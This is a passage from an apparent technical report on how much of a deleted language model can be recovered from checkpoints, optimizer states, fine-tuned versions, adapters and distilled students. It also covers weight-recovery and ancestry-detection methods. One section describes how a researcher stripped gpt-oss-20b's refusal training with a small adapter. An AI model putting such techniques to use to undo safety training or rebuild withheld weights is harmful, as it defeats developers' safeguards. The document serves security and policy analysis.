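Li and colleagues at ByteDance compared merging checkpoints with actually decaying the learning rate, using a model with 13 billion weights. They trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens at a constant rate, then continued in two separate runs of 250 billion tokens each, one at that rate and one with decay. Early on, averages of the constant-rate checkpoints clearly outperformed the models from both runs. Later, the averages performed about as well as the decayed model.

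A merged model can score much higher than a single checkpoint. On HumanEval, a test of short programming problems, merging raised the 13-billion-weight model's score from 31.1 to 36.6 and a 100-billion-weight model's score from 54.3 to 61.6. These comparisons used checkpoints from the constant-rate phase, where merging has the most error to correct.

Ant Group ran a similar experiment for *WSM*, using a model with 16.3 billion weights that had already trained on 10.2 trillion tokens. The researchers trained it on another 400 billion tokens of high-quality text, once with a decaying learning rate and once with a constant rate, saving a checkpoint every 25 billion tokens in the constant-rate run. The best checkpoint from the decay run averaged 62.67 across their benchmarks, and the best model merged from the constant-rate checkpoints averaged 63.95. After supervised fine-tuning, the merged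 model still scored higher, at 64.07 to 62.90.

The merged model did not beat the decayed model on every measure, as its error at predicting text was slightly higher (0.697 against 0.675). This hardly matters to someone rebuilding a model, because benchmark scores are closer to what people use a model for. But it does show that merging produces a near reconstruction, a different model of about equal quality.

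The Ant Group team also tested merging at five earlier points in the run, from 2 trillion to 10 trillion tokens. At each point, they averaged four checkpoints from the latest 100 billion tokens and compared the result with a full 100-billion-token decay run. The scores were close every time. Someone with only checkpoints from the middle of a run can therefore average them to estimate, and largely obtain, the result of a decay from that point.

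In another test, the researchers averaged different numbers of checkpoints from a fixed span of 80 billion training tokens and found that few checkpoints were needed.

| Checkpoints averaged | Tokens between checkpoints | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 60.33 |
| 2 | 40 billion | 62.77 |
| 4 | 20 billion | 63.36 |
| 8 | 10 billion | 63.78 |
| 16 | 5 billion | 63.63 |

Merging two checkpoints brought most of the gain. The gain from the second checkpoint may look larger than it was, because scores rose by about 15 points in one category, language modeling, and by only 0.6 to 1.9 in the others. Even so, merging is still possible when a developer keeps only a few checkpoints from late in the run.

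The best spacing between merged checkpoints depends on the model. Li and colleagues found that about 8 billion tokens worked best for their 13-billion-weight model, and about 80 billion for their 100-billion-weight model. They also found that merging early in training can make a model worse, because the weights are still changing too fast. A rebuilder can try several combinations and test each one, since averaging takes almost no computation.

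Merging checkpoints seems to be a good substitute for a short learning-rate decay but a weaker one for a long decay. Nvidia trained Nemotron 3 Super on 25 trillion tokens and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, or about 25 billion tokens, for a total of roughly 1,000. While the learning rate was constant, the best merged model beat the latest checkpoint by 2 to 4 points on average across 12 benchmarks. The lead shrank as the learning rate decayed over the last 5 trillion tokens, until the two were about equal. In separate tests on the smaller Nemotron architecture, merging beat decay when both covered about 500 billion tokens, but not when they covered 1 trillion or more.

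The base checkpoint that Nvidia chose for post-training was a merge, an average of checkpoints saved over 500 billion tokens of training. With one save every 25 billion tokens, such a merge takes about 20 checkpoints, or just under 5 TB at 16 bits per weight. Anyone who has those checkpoints and knows each one's share in the average can recompute the merged file, up to rounding, without any training, so deleting only that file would achieve very little.

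*Nemotron 3 Super* also describes a last phase of pre-training on 51 billion tokens with very long contexts, but does not state whether it came before or after the merge. If it came after, a recomputed merge would lack that training, which amounts to about 0.2% of the pre-training tokens. Olmo 3's developers merged two parallel runs during mid-training, so somebody with the weights from both runs could likewise recreate the average and would then have to repeat only the later stages.

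### What merging cannot supply

Averaging checkpoints can't make up for training data that none of them has seen. In Ant Group's experiment, the constant-rate model had trained on the same high-quality text as the decayed one, so the result shows only that merging can replace the decay. Developers often switch to better data at about the time the decay begins, as Nvidia did for the last fifth of Nemotron 3 Super's pre-training. Someone whose newest checkpoint predates that switch can remove some of the noise by merging, but the resulting model still won't have learned from the last 5 trillion tokens.

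The gap is wider for checkpoints saved before post-training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), the chief science officer of Anthropic, discusses whether companies should use pre-training loss to set limits on AI development. Kaplan notes that this loss, which measures how well a base model predicts text, doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. Reinforcement learning teaches models to solve science problems and write code, among other things. A base model lacks what that training adds, so it is less useful to somebody rebuilding the final model.

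Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) summarizes figures that Anthropic published. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical pre-training losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on an index that Anthropic computes from many capability tests. GPT-4.5 had a better pre-training loss than o3, OpenAI's reasoning model, but scored only 137 to o3's 149. Anthropic used different evaluation settings for different models, so small gaps on the index may not mean much. The gap between GPT-4.5 and o3 is large enough to suggest that a better base model can't make up for missing reinforcement learning.

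How much work a rebuilder would save therefore depends on how the developer divided its compute among the stages of training. For example, the final training run of DeepSeek-V3, an open model from December 2024, used about 2.79 million GPU-hours, of which about 2.66 million went into pre-training. Someone with the checkpoint from the end of pre-training would already have had the result of 95% of that compute. The remaining 0.13 million GPU-hours would cost about $260,000 at $2 per hour.

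Developers have since shifted compute toward reinforcement learning, though frontier companies rarely publish the split. For Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, released in 2025, post-training took about 22% of the compute. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) estimates how a developer should divide a given compute budget to get the best results from reinforcement learning. The researchers trained models of several sizes and fitted curves to the results. The best share for reinforcement learning rose from about 20% for a model with 50 million weights to about 28% for one with 680 million.

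Those models are more than a thousand times smaller than many frontier models, so the percentages may not carry over. If the trend continued, the best share for a frontier model would be higher than 28%. Companies also don't have to follow the optimum for small models, and they may spend more on reinforcement learning because it improves performance on the tasks their customers pay for.

The table holds DeepSeek-V3's pre-training compute fixed at 2.66 million GPU-hours and varies $p$, the share of total compute used after pre-training. The remaining work is then $2.66 \times p/(1-p)$ million GPU-hours.

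| Share of compute after pre-training | Where the share comes from | GPU-hours still needed | Cost at $2 per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | DeepSeek-V3 | 0.13 million | $0.26 million |
| 22% | Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | 0.75 million | $1.5 million |
| 28% | Best split for the 680-million-weight model | 1.03 million | $2.1 million |
| 50% | Hypothetical | 2.66 million | $5.3 million |

If pre-training and later training each took half of the compute, someone with the same base checkpoint would have about 20 times as much training left to do as with DeepSeek-V3. The checkpoint would still save them half of the total compute. Pre-training a frontier model also takes far more compute than pre-training DeepSeek-V3 did, and the compute needed to finish the model grows in proportion.

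These sums assume that the rebuilder has the tasks, graders and software for post-training. Lambert (2026), who runs Trillium Labs and has worked on open post-training for years, warns in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* that complete post-training at the frontier is quickly becoming less accessible because of the resources it takes, much as pre-training was in early 2023. If Lambert is right, a leftover base model is less useful to a small group than it was two years ago, unless saved rollouts can replace some of the reinforcement learning.

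Checkpoints saved during reinforcement learning are much more dangerous to leave behind. If half of a model's compute went into reinforcement learning and a checkpoint survives from three-quarters of the way through it, only an eighth of the total compute is missing. The model can already reason and use tools by then, and for many purposes a thief might not bother to finish the run.

### What optimizer states contain

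A full training checkpoint is several times as large as the model because it includes the optimizer state. Some of that extra data is a second copy of the model, and the rest is nearly useless without the weights. Whether the model can be recovered from a partial checkpoint therefore depends largely on which part survives.

Adam's running averages of each weight's gradient ($m$) and of its square ($v$) both start at zero, so they are too small during the first steps. At step $t$, Adam corrects for this before it updates the weight:

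$$\hat m_t = \frac{m_t}{1-\beta_1^t}, \qquad \hat v_t = \frac{v_t}{1-\beta_2^t}.$$

The average $m_t$ sets the update's direction, and dividing by $\sqrt{\hat v_t}$ keeps weights with large gradients from moving too far. Many runs, including Nemotron 3 Super's, use a variant called AdamW, which also shrinks every weight slightly at each step.

Most of the arithmetic in training uses low-precision numbers, commonly 16-bit, because they are faster and take up less memory. But near the end of a run, an update can be so small that rounding the weight to 16 bits erases it. Training programs therefore also keep a 32-bit version of each weight, add the updates to that, and round it to get the 16-bit version used in the arithmetic.

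| Item | Typical bytes per weight | Enough to run the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Working copy at 16 bits | 2 | Yes |
| High-precision copy at 32 bits | 4 | Yes, after rounding |
| Running average $m$ | 4 | No |
| Running average $v$ | 4 | No |

The last three items add up to 12 bytes per weight. Solar Open's checkpoints measure 1,295 GB each for 102 billion weights, or 12.7 bytes per weight, so they almost certainly contain a high-precision copy. Other runs store the running averages in fewer bytes, which makes the total smaller.

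Rounding the 32-bit copy of the weights reproduces the working weights, so the copy is at least as good as the deployed model. Depending on the training software, this copy may be in files labeled as optimizer state rather than as the model, so deleting every file with "model" in its name could leave a complete, higher-precision copy behind.

A checkpoint can also survive with a part missing. For each Solar Open checkpoint, 48 of the 60 training machines wrote about 26 GB each, and the other 12 wrote only about 2 GB each. Losing the part written by one of the 48 would damage that checkpoint. But the run saved hundreds of others, and one from two hours earlier could replace the missing part with nearly the same numbers.

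### Why the running averages don't reveal the weights

If only $m$ and $v$ survive, nobody can work out the weights from them. Leaving out AdamW's shrinking, the final value of a weight is its random starting value minus the sum of every update in the run:

$$w_T = w_0 - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_t\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon}.$$

The last saved $m$ and $v$ determine only the last term of this sum. They hold very little information about earlier steps because old gradients fade from the averages. Nvidia and Ant Group both used $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.95$. At these settings, gradients more than 100 steps old make up $0.9^{100}$, or about 0.003%, of $m$, and $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%, of $v$. Nemotron 3 Super trained for almost a million steps, so its last saved averages reflect roughly the last ten-thousandth of the run.

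Two weights can also have the same $m$ and $v$ but different values, such as 0.3 and −0.8, if their recent gradients were similar. A researcher might be able to tell from the averages which weights were still changing quickly or had large gradients. This would help someone who was already training the model, but nobody could use the averages alone to answer benchmark questions.

### Resuming without the running averages

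The opposite case, in which the weights survive without $m$ and $v$, is much less serious. The model runs as before, and the only cost comes when somebody wants to train it further. Adam then starts again from zero. At the first step, the corrections give $\hat m_1 = g_1$ and $\hat v_1 = g_1^2$, so the update is

$$\alpha\,\frac{g_1}{|g_1|+\epsilon} \approx \pm\alpha.$$

The first update after an abrupt restart moves almost every weight by the full learning rate $\alpha$, in a direction set by a single batch of text. In an established run, the gradients averaged in $m$ partly cancel, so the updates are smaller. If a weight's gradients were pure noise, a typical update at $\beta_1 = 0.9$ would be about $0.23\,\alpha$, less than a quarter of the first update after a restart. An abrupt restart can therefore disturb a model that had settled, and at a high learning rate it might cause a loss spike.

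The usual remedy is to start with a very low learning rate and raise it while the optimizer rebuilds its averages. This takes roughly 100 steps at the settings above. For Nemotron 3 Super, 100 steps would be about 2.5 billion tokens, or 0.01% of pre-training. Losing the averages rules out an exact replay of the run, which would also need the original data order and logs, but it matters little to a rebuilder who only wants a model of about equal capability. People who fine-tune openly released models nearly always start without the original optimizer state, as did the users who built dozens of new models on the leaked Mistral file.

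## Can a deleted model be recovered from its fine-tuned versions?

A developer may delete a final model and forget the versions that product teams or customers made from it. Fine-tuning adds a change to each matrix of weights:

$$W' = W + \Delta.$$

Fine-tuning changes a matrix $W$ of the deleted model by a total of $\Delta$, giving $W' = W + \Delta$. A fully fine-tuned version stores $W'$ for every matrix in the model, so it runs without the original. If $\Delta$ is small, it is nearly the same model as the deleted one.

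Most adapters use a method called LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves $W$ alone and learns the change as a product of two thin matrices:

$$\Delta = BA, \qquad B \in \mathbb{R}^{d\times r},\quad A \in \mathbb{R}^{r\times k}.$$

The rank $r$ is the number of independent directions in which the change can move the matrix, and it is usually small. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has 16.8 million weights, while a rank-16 adapter for it has 131,072, less than 1% as many. Engineers often merge the adapter into the model by computing $W + BA$ and saving the result, which is a complete model. An adapter stored alone consists only of $B$ and $A$, which have far too few numbers to contain the model.

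An adapter doesn't work well with every substitute for its original base model. *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (2025) points out that a change learned on one base model may not help when added to another. *Unmerge* (2026) subtracted a small image classifier's original weights from its fine-tuned ones. Subtracting a different published checkpoint of the same architecture gave catastrophic results, because the difference then mixed two unrelated training runs.

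The adapter is much more useful for recovery if the merged version also survives. Subtracting the adapter's update $BA$ from the merged weights $W'$ gives the deleted weights, $W = W' - BA$, up to rounding.

### How much does further training change?

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published models before and after each stage of post-training. They counted a weight as unchanged if it moved by no more than 0.00001.

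Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% of the weights unchanged, while reinforcement learning and preference tuning left between 68.5% and 96% unchanged. DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-Zero from the base model of DeepSeek-V3 with more than 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning, and 86% of the base model's weights were still unchanged. Larger models in a family tended to change less. For example, preference tuning left 81% of the weights unchanged in an 8-billion-weight Tulu 3 model and 95% in the 70-billion-weight one.

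These percentages don't measure capability. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning training changed only 14% of the weights, so someone with just the base model would have most of the final weights but little of the reasoning ability. The same finding helps someone trying to rebuild a deleted model from a later version. If a team gave the deleted model another round of reinforcement learning, the resulting model probably still contains most of the deleted weights.

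Supervised fine-tuning changes more weights, but it tends to preserve their overall structure. Researchers can split a weight matrix into directions, called singular vectors, each with a strength, called its singular value. *Weight Spectra Induced Efficient Model Adaptation* (2025) reports that the strengths in Llama 3 8B before and after fine-tuning on commonsense questions overlapped substantially, although the largest ones grew. *Pretraining Induces a Reusable Spectral Basis for Downstream Task Adaptation* (2026) reports that the strongest directions are also highly stable.

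### Estimating the original from several versions

Nobody can tell from only one fine-tuned version which part of $W'$ is $W$ and which is $\Delta$. Several versions of one original share the same $W$, so comparing them can reveal it. The table shows a three-row matrix and three merged versions of it. To keep the example simple, each version's adapter has rank 1 and changes a single row.

| | Row 1 | Row 2 | Row 3 |
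|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted original | 2, 1, 4 | 3, 0, 1 | 1, 5, 2 |
| Version A | 3, 3, 5 | 3, 0, 1 | 1, 5, 2 |
| Version B | 2, 1, 4 | 5, 1, 0 | 1, 5, 2 |
| Version C | 2, 1, 4 | 3, 0, 1 | 1, 6, 4 |
| Average of A, B and C | 2.33, 1.67, 4.33 | 3.67, 0.33, 0.67 | 1, 5.33, 2.67 |

Averaging three fine-tuned versions of a model leaves a third of every change in the result. Comparing the versions works better. In a three-row weight matrix, for example, version A might differ from B in rows 1 and 2, and from C in rows 1 and 3. If each adapter changed only one row, A's change must be in row 1, so A's other two rows are original and B has the original row 1. A real adapter usually changes every row, but only along a few directions, and the same reasoning applies to directions.

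*Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* (Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen, 2024) was the first paper to show that this works on real models. Its method searches for a single matrix that differs from each fine-tuned version by only a low-rank change. The method was tested on an image classifier (ViT), the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the language model Mistral-7B. The Stable Diffusion adapters came from a public marketplace. The table converts the paper's results into a typical error per weight, the square root of the mean squared error.

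| Original model | Versions used | Error of one version | Error of the average | Error after recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 5 | $5\times10^{-3}$ | $2\times10^{-3}$ | $1\times10^{-8}$ |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 5 | $3\times10^{-4}$ | $2\times10^{-4}$ | $1\times10^{-9}$ |
| Mistral-7B, supervised fine-tuning | 12 | $5\times10^{-5}$ | $2\times10^{-5}$ | $6\times10^{-9}$ |
| Mistral-7B, preference tuning | 8 | $1\times10^{-5}$ | $4\times10^{-6}$ | $9\times10^{-12}$ |

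The reconstruction is exact for practical purposes. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, neighboring values near 0.01 are about $6\times10^{-5}$ apart, thousands of times the error after recovery. Recovering Mistral-7B took less than five minutes on a cluster of desktop GPUs, and the method needs no training data. It also worked with adapters of different ranks. When the researchers mixed in a version made from Stable Diffusion 1.4, they could detect it because its difference from the others was not low-rank.

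Recovery this precise presumably requires versions saved with more than 16 bits per weight. Many developers save merged models at 16 bits, and the rounding adds a small error that isn't low-rank, so recovery from those files would probably be close but not exact.

Similar adapters could also make recovery harder. *Rethinking Parameter Sharing for LLM Fine-Tuning with Multiple LoRAs* (2025) notes that adapters trained for different tasks often have very similar $A$ matrices. If they were identical, then for any matrix $X$ of the right size,

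$$W + B_iA = (W + XA) + (B_i - X)A.$$

If every version had the same $A$, the wrong original $W + XA$ would fit them all as well as the right one, however many were collected. Real $A$ matrices are not identical, and Horwitz and colleagues succeeded with adapters made by strangers. But a set of very similar adapters may be less useful for recovering the original than its size suggests.

Two years later, *LoREnc* (Ahn, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) still described this method as the state of the art in weight recovery. The paper presents a defense for models that run on phones. The defense moves the strongest directions from the stored model into the adapters and keeps part of the adapters in secure hardware. An authorized user can run the fine-tuned version but never gets the original weights. In tests on Stable Diffusion, the recovery error stayed high even when the attacker had many fine-tuned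 versions.

Retraining was a more effective attack. On a measure of how well images match their prompts, the original model scored 0.267 and the protected one 0.118. After training on 100,000 examples, the protected model scored 0.231, regaining about three-quarters of the loss. The defense is therefore better at preventing exact recovery than at keeping someone from getting a useful model.

### When fine-tuning changed the whole model

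Horwitz and colleagues left recovery from full fine-tuning as an open problem and called it "probably hardest". The low-rank method doesn't apply there, and averaging the versions works only if their changes cancel out.

Averaging a model's fine-tuned versions may not recover the original. In *Model Stock*, Jang, Yun and Han (2024) fine-tuned an image model called CLIP 50 times on the same task, varying only the random seed. The resulting models lay at nearly equal distances from a center that was not the original model. Averaging five of them cut the typical distance to the center from 13.1 to 5.6 and raised accuracy on the fine-tuning task from 79.7% to 80.5%, so the average kept the effects of fine-tuning.

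Their measurements imply a limit. If every version is at distance $\ell$ from the original and any two changes form an angle $\theta$, the average of $N$ versions is at distance

$$\ell\sqrt{\cos\theta + \frac{1-\cos\theta}{N}}.$$

When the versions' changes are unrelated, the angle $\theta$ between them is 90°, and averaging four versions halves the distance to the original model. If $\theta$ were 60°, averaging even unlimited versions would leave about 71% of that distance. Customers who fine-tune for different purposes probably produce less similar changes than 50 runs on one task, so averaging their versions should work better. But their versions may still share some changes, such as a common answer format, which averaging can't remove.

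The adapter method doesn't apply to versions made by reinforcement learning. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the changes affect few weights but have more than 99% of the maximum possible rank. However, a value that several versions share is probably the original one. In two runs that differed only in their random seed, each changed about 37% of the weights, and about 60% of those also changed in the other run. Roughly 22% of all weights therefore changed in both runs, and at least one version kept the original value of each of the other 78%. More versions would help show which value was the original, but weights that every run changed would remain uncertain.

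### What a specialized or safety-trained version keeps

Someone who wants a capable model usually does not need the exact original, because they can run a complete fine-tuned version instead. The original matters more if fine-tuning removed an ability or taught the model to refuse certain requests.

Jain and colleagues (2023) argued that fine-tuning rarely alters a model's underlying capabilities but typically adds a thin "wrapper" that hides them, and that a little further training can bring them back. If they are right, a censored version of a deleted model still contains most of what the censorship was meant to block. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes this argument and therefore advocates filtering the pre-training data, so that the model never learns the dangerous material.

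An experiment with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, an open model with 21 billion weights, supports the wrapper view. OpenAI released the model in August 2025 after training it to reason and to refuse harmful requests. Within two weeks, the researcher Jack Morris had published a version that behaves much like a base model. VentureBeat's *This researcher turned OpenAI's open weights model gpt-oss-20b into a non-reasoning base* (2025) reports that Morris trained an adapter, equal in size to 0.3% of the model's weights, on about 20,000 web documents. This took four days on eight GPUs, which would cost about $1,500 at $2 per GPU-hour.

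The new model continued ordinary text, no longer reasoned step by step by default, and answered requests the original refused. It also reproduced passages from three of the six books Morris tried. The adapter's training text was too small to be a likely source of these passages, so the model had probably memorized them before OpenAI's post-training and retained them through it.

Morris recovered the base model's behavior but not its weights. In reply to critics, Morris said the work had recovered the model's distribution, meaning the probabilities it assigns to possible next tokens, "with some error". Different weights can produce similar probabilities, and outsiders can't measure the error without OpenAI's base model. Some of the post-training also survived. Morris's model sometimes acted like a polite assistant when a prompt resembled a chat, and it could still reason in the original chat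 format. In *gpt-oss-20b-base*, published under the name jxm, Morris expected it to perform somewhat worse at those original uses.

Fine-tuning for one task also routinely degrades abilities that the training data never targeted, as Abro and Tahir (2026) note in *Spectral Unforgetting*. They propose a repair that requires no retraining, but it needs both the fine-tuned model and the original checkpoint, which someone trying to replace a deleted original wouldn't have.

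*Outside the Purview of the Reward* (2026) measures one such loss and its repair. The researchers trained a model to extract answers from texts in Indian languages, then trained it further with a different reward. Its F1 score, which measures how closely its answers match the correct ones, fell from 50.4 to 17.7. Just twenty steps of distillation, with the earlier checkpoint as the teacher, raised it to 47.1. The result doesn't show that the damaged model could have recovered without that checkpoint. The repaired model's answers also remained longer than the teacher's, and the researchers tested the repair on only one benchmark.

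If an old base model also survives, a specialized version may supply some of the data needed to rebuild the deleted model, even if it has lost some of the deleted model's abilities. *Extracting alignment data in open models* shows that post-trained models readily reproduce examples from their own post-training. Training a base model on the extracted examples restored a meaningful part of the post-trained model's performance.

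### Recognizing a descendant

The original of a fine-tuned model can usually be identified from the fine-tuned model's weights, even if that model has a new name, a new owner and no record of where it came from. Every model starts training from random numbers, and the order of its internal units is arbitrary. Fine-tuning normally preserves this order, so each unit in the fine-tuned version most resembles the unit in the same position in the original. If two models were trained independently, the positions of their most similar units match only by chance.

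In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) developed a statistical test for whether two models' weights are related. Among 21 models with the Llama 2 architecture, it correctly identified all 69 related pairs. One of the models, Llemma, had trained on another 750 billion tokens after Llama 2, more than a third of the original amount. They also confirmed that miqu-70b, the model leaked from Mistral, descends from Llama 2. Reordering a model's units can defeat this test, so they developed a second one that finds the matching units first. The second test also identified which layers of a larger Llama model Meta had used to make a smaller one. Both tests count a distilled student as independent because it shares no weights with its teacher.

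Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, report perfect accuracy on LeaFBench, a benchmark for ancestry detection on which two earlier methods had already exceeded 99%. Their method compares one pair of matrices at a time, without running either model. They acknowledge that some deliberate combinations of changes might still prevent detection. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) reconstructs whole family trees from model weights, including which model came first.

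Identifying a model's descendants is less reliable without access to the weights. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) compared only the outputs of more than 600 models with up to 4 billion weights. Between 90% and 95% of the models they flagged as descendants were descendants, but they missed 10% to 20% of the true ones. Zhang and Goldstein point out that unrelated models can also give nearly identical answers to open-ended questions.

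Most of these methods compare two sets of weights, which is a problem once the original is gone. In *Who Built This Model?*, Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) use a much smaller fingerprint, which records one number for each weight matrix, the square root of the sum of its squared weights. In tests on more than 110 pairs of models, the pattern of these numbers across layers distinguished between pairs that were unrelated, pairs from the same series and pairs with a common base. With seven matrices per layer, an 80-layer model has a fingerprint of 560 numbers. A developer could safely keep the fingerprint after deleting the model and compare it with that of any suspicious file, since nobody could rebuild billions of weights from so few numbers.

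## How much of a deleted model survives in distilled students and saved outputs?

A distilled student shares no weights with its teacher, so it still works after the teacher is deleted. Everything it learned from the teacher came from the teacher's outputs. Developers often save those outputs, and anyone who has them can train a new student after the teacher is gone.

### Three ways to train a student

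The simplest method is to collect the teacher's answers to many questions and train the student to predict them token by token. This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on text that a model wrote. For a question $x$ and an answer with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, training minimizes

$$L_{\text{text}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log q(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $q$ is the probability that the student gives to the next token and $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before it.

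A text records only the token that the teacher picked at each position. To pick it, the teacher computed a probability $p$ for every token $v$ in its vocabulary, and a student can learn from all of these probabilities:

$$L_{\text{prob}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \sum_{v} p(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\log \frac{p(v \mid x, y_{<t})}{q(v \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero only when teacher and student agree completely. Suppose the teacher gives three tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, while the student gives them 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The divergence is about 0.088, and training moves all three of the student's probabilities toward the teacher's. A saved text would contain just one of the three tokens, so the student would need many similar texts to learn how likely the others were.

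Saving a model's output probabilities takes much more space than saving its text. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens and two bytes per probability, saving every probability for a billion tokens would take 300 TB. But most of the probability usually falls on a few tokens, and *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) estimates the divergence from only the top 32. At six bytes per entry, saving only those 32 would take about 192 GB per billion tokens.

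In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answers and the teacher grades every token of them. Training typically minimizes the divergence in the other direction, averaged over the student's answers:

$$L_{\text{on-policy}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q} \left[\, \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \frac{q(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} \right].$$

A student trained only on the teacher's answers gets no examples of what the teacher would do after one of the student's own mistakes. On-policy distillation fixes this by having the teacher grade every token of the student's own attempts. This also gives more feedback than reinforcement learning, which often produces a single score for a whole attempt. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, a single score provides a roughly fixed number of bits however long the attempt is, while the information from per-token grades grows with its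 length.

Training a student on saved texts or saved probabilities still works after the teacher model is deleted. On-policy distillation no longer works, because the teacher has to score answers that the student writes during training. A late checkpoint or a quantized copy of the teacher could score them instead, but someone who has either would have little need to train a student.

### What DeepSeek-R1's students kept

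The Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, together with six students. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's report, DeepSeek made the students by training open models from the Qwen and Llama families on 804,745 texts averaging 5,355 tokens, or about 4.3 billion tokens in all. Each student went through the texts two or three times and received no reinforcement learning. The table compares five of them with R1 on competition mathematics (AIME 2024 and MATH-500), graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) and programming (LiveCodeBench).

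| Model | Weights | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Llama student | 70 billion | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |

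The 32-billion-weight student has about 5% of R1's weights and reached 87% to 97% of its scores on these tests. The student came even closer to the intermediate R1 checkpoint that wrote the roughly 600,000 reasoning texts it was trained on. That checkpoint scored 74.0 on AIME 2024, 1.4 points above the student. DeepSeek had removed the wrong answers, so the texts were better than the checkpoint's average output.

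These scores partly reflect abilities the students had before they were trained on R1's texts. Other companies had already pre-trained them on trillions of tokens, and the texts mainly taught them to reason at length.

*Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) estimates that a later R1 student with 8 billion weights took $8.5 \times 10^{20}$ operations, about 97% of them to generate the teacher's text. The estimate assumes 600 million tokens of text, a seventh of what DeepSeek reports for the first students. It also counts all of the teacher's weights, although R1 uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. With 4.3 billion tokens and 37 billion teacher weights, generating the text takes $3.2 \times 10^{20}$ operations, and training the student for two or three passes takes $4$ to $6 \times 10^{20}$. Somebody who already has saved texts only needs to do the training. Even for a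 student with 32 billion weights, this training takes about 0.2% of the compute used to pre-train Olmo 3 at the same size and costs around $5,000.

DeepSeek also tested whether a model of that size could learn to reason as well without a teacher. After more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, the base model Qwen2.5-32B scored 47.0 on AIME 2024, against the student's 72.6. With better reinforcement learning, the base model can outscore the student, at least on easier problems. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that another team's version of the same base model averaged 93.6% on three mathematics tests, while the R1 student averaged 91.4%. So the texts are a shortcut to this level of reasoning, but not the only way to reach it.

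### What is lost with the live teacher

Alibaba measured how much live grading adds in the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). It first trained a model with 8 billion weights on texts from larger Qwen3 models, then continued from that point in two ways, using only mathematics and programming questions.

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA Diamond | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
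| Teacher's texts only | 55.0 | 42.8 | 42.0 | 55.6 | – |
| Texts, then reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 55.5 | 52.9 | 61.3 | 17,920 |
| Texts, then on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 65.5 | 60.3 | 63.3 | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation beat reinforcement learning on every test with a tenth of the GPU-hours. If somebody had deleted the larger models after the first stage, which trained the student on their text, the student would have stayed at 55.0 on AIME 2024 until it was trained with reinforcement learning. That would have recovered about two-thirds of the gain from on-policy distillation. But the first stage was only meant as a foundation, so training on text alone could probably achieve more than 55.0.

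On-policy distillation is also fast, so brief access to the teacher can be enough. In *Does On-Policy Distillation Need to Complete Every Rollout?* (2026), a base model with 1.7 billion weights learned mathematics from a teacher with 4 billion. Its accuracy rose from 11.7% to 30.1% in 250 training steps, and two-thirds of the gain came in the first 50.

### Where students fall short

Mathematics and programming tests overstate how much of the original model a distilled student retains. Alibaba's researchers tested R1 and its 70-billion-weight student on a much wider set of tasks, and the student's score as a share of R1's varied enormously.

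| Test | What it measures | R1 | Student | Student's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Competition mathematics | 97.3 | 94.5 | 97% |
| MMLU-Redux | General knowledge | 92.9 | 89.3 | 96% |
| AIME 2024 | Harder mathematics | 79.8 | 70.0 | 88% |
| BFCL v3 | Use of software tools | 56.9 | 49.3 | 87% |
| INCLUDE | Regional knowledge in 44 languages | 82.7 | 62.1 | 75% |
| Creative Writing v3 | Fiction | 85.5 | 62.1 | 73% |
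| Arena-Hard | Open-ended requests | 92.3 | 60.6 | 66% |
| MT-AIME2024 | AIME 2024 in 55 languages | 73.5 | 29.3 | 40% |

The last row shows that R1's score fell by about 6 points when the AIME problems were translated, while the student's fell by about 41. The student had learned to solve such problems in one language but often couldn't solve them in another. By DeepSeek's figures, mathematics and code made up 92% of the tokens in the student's training texts, and the mathematics was mostly in Chinese and English.

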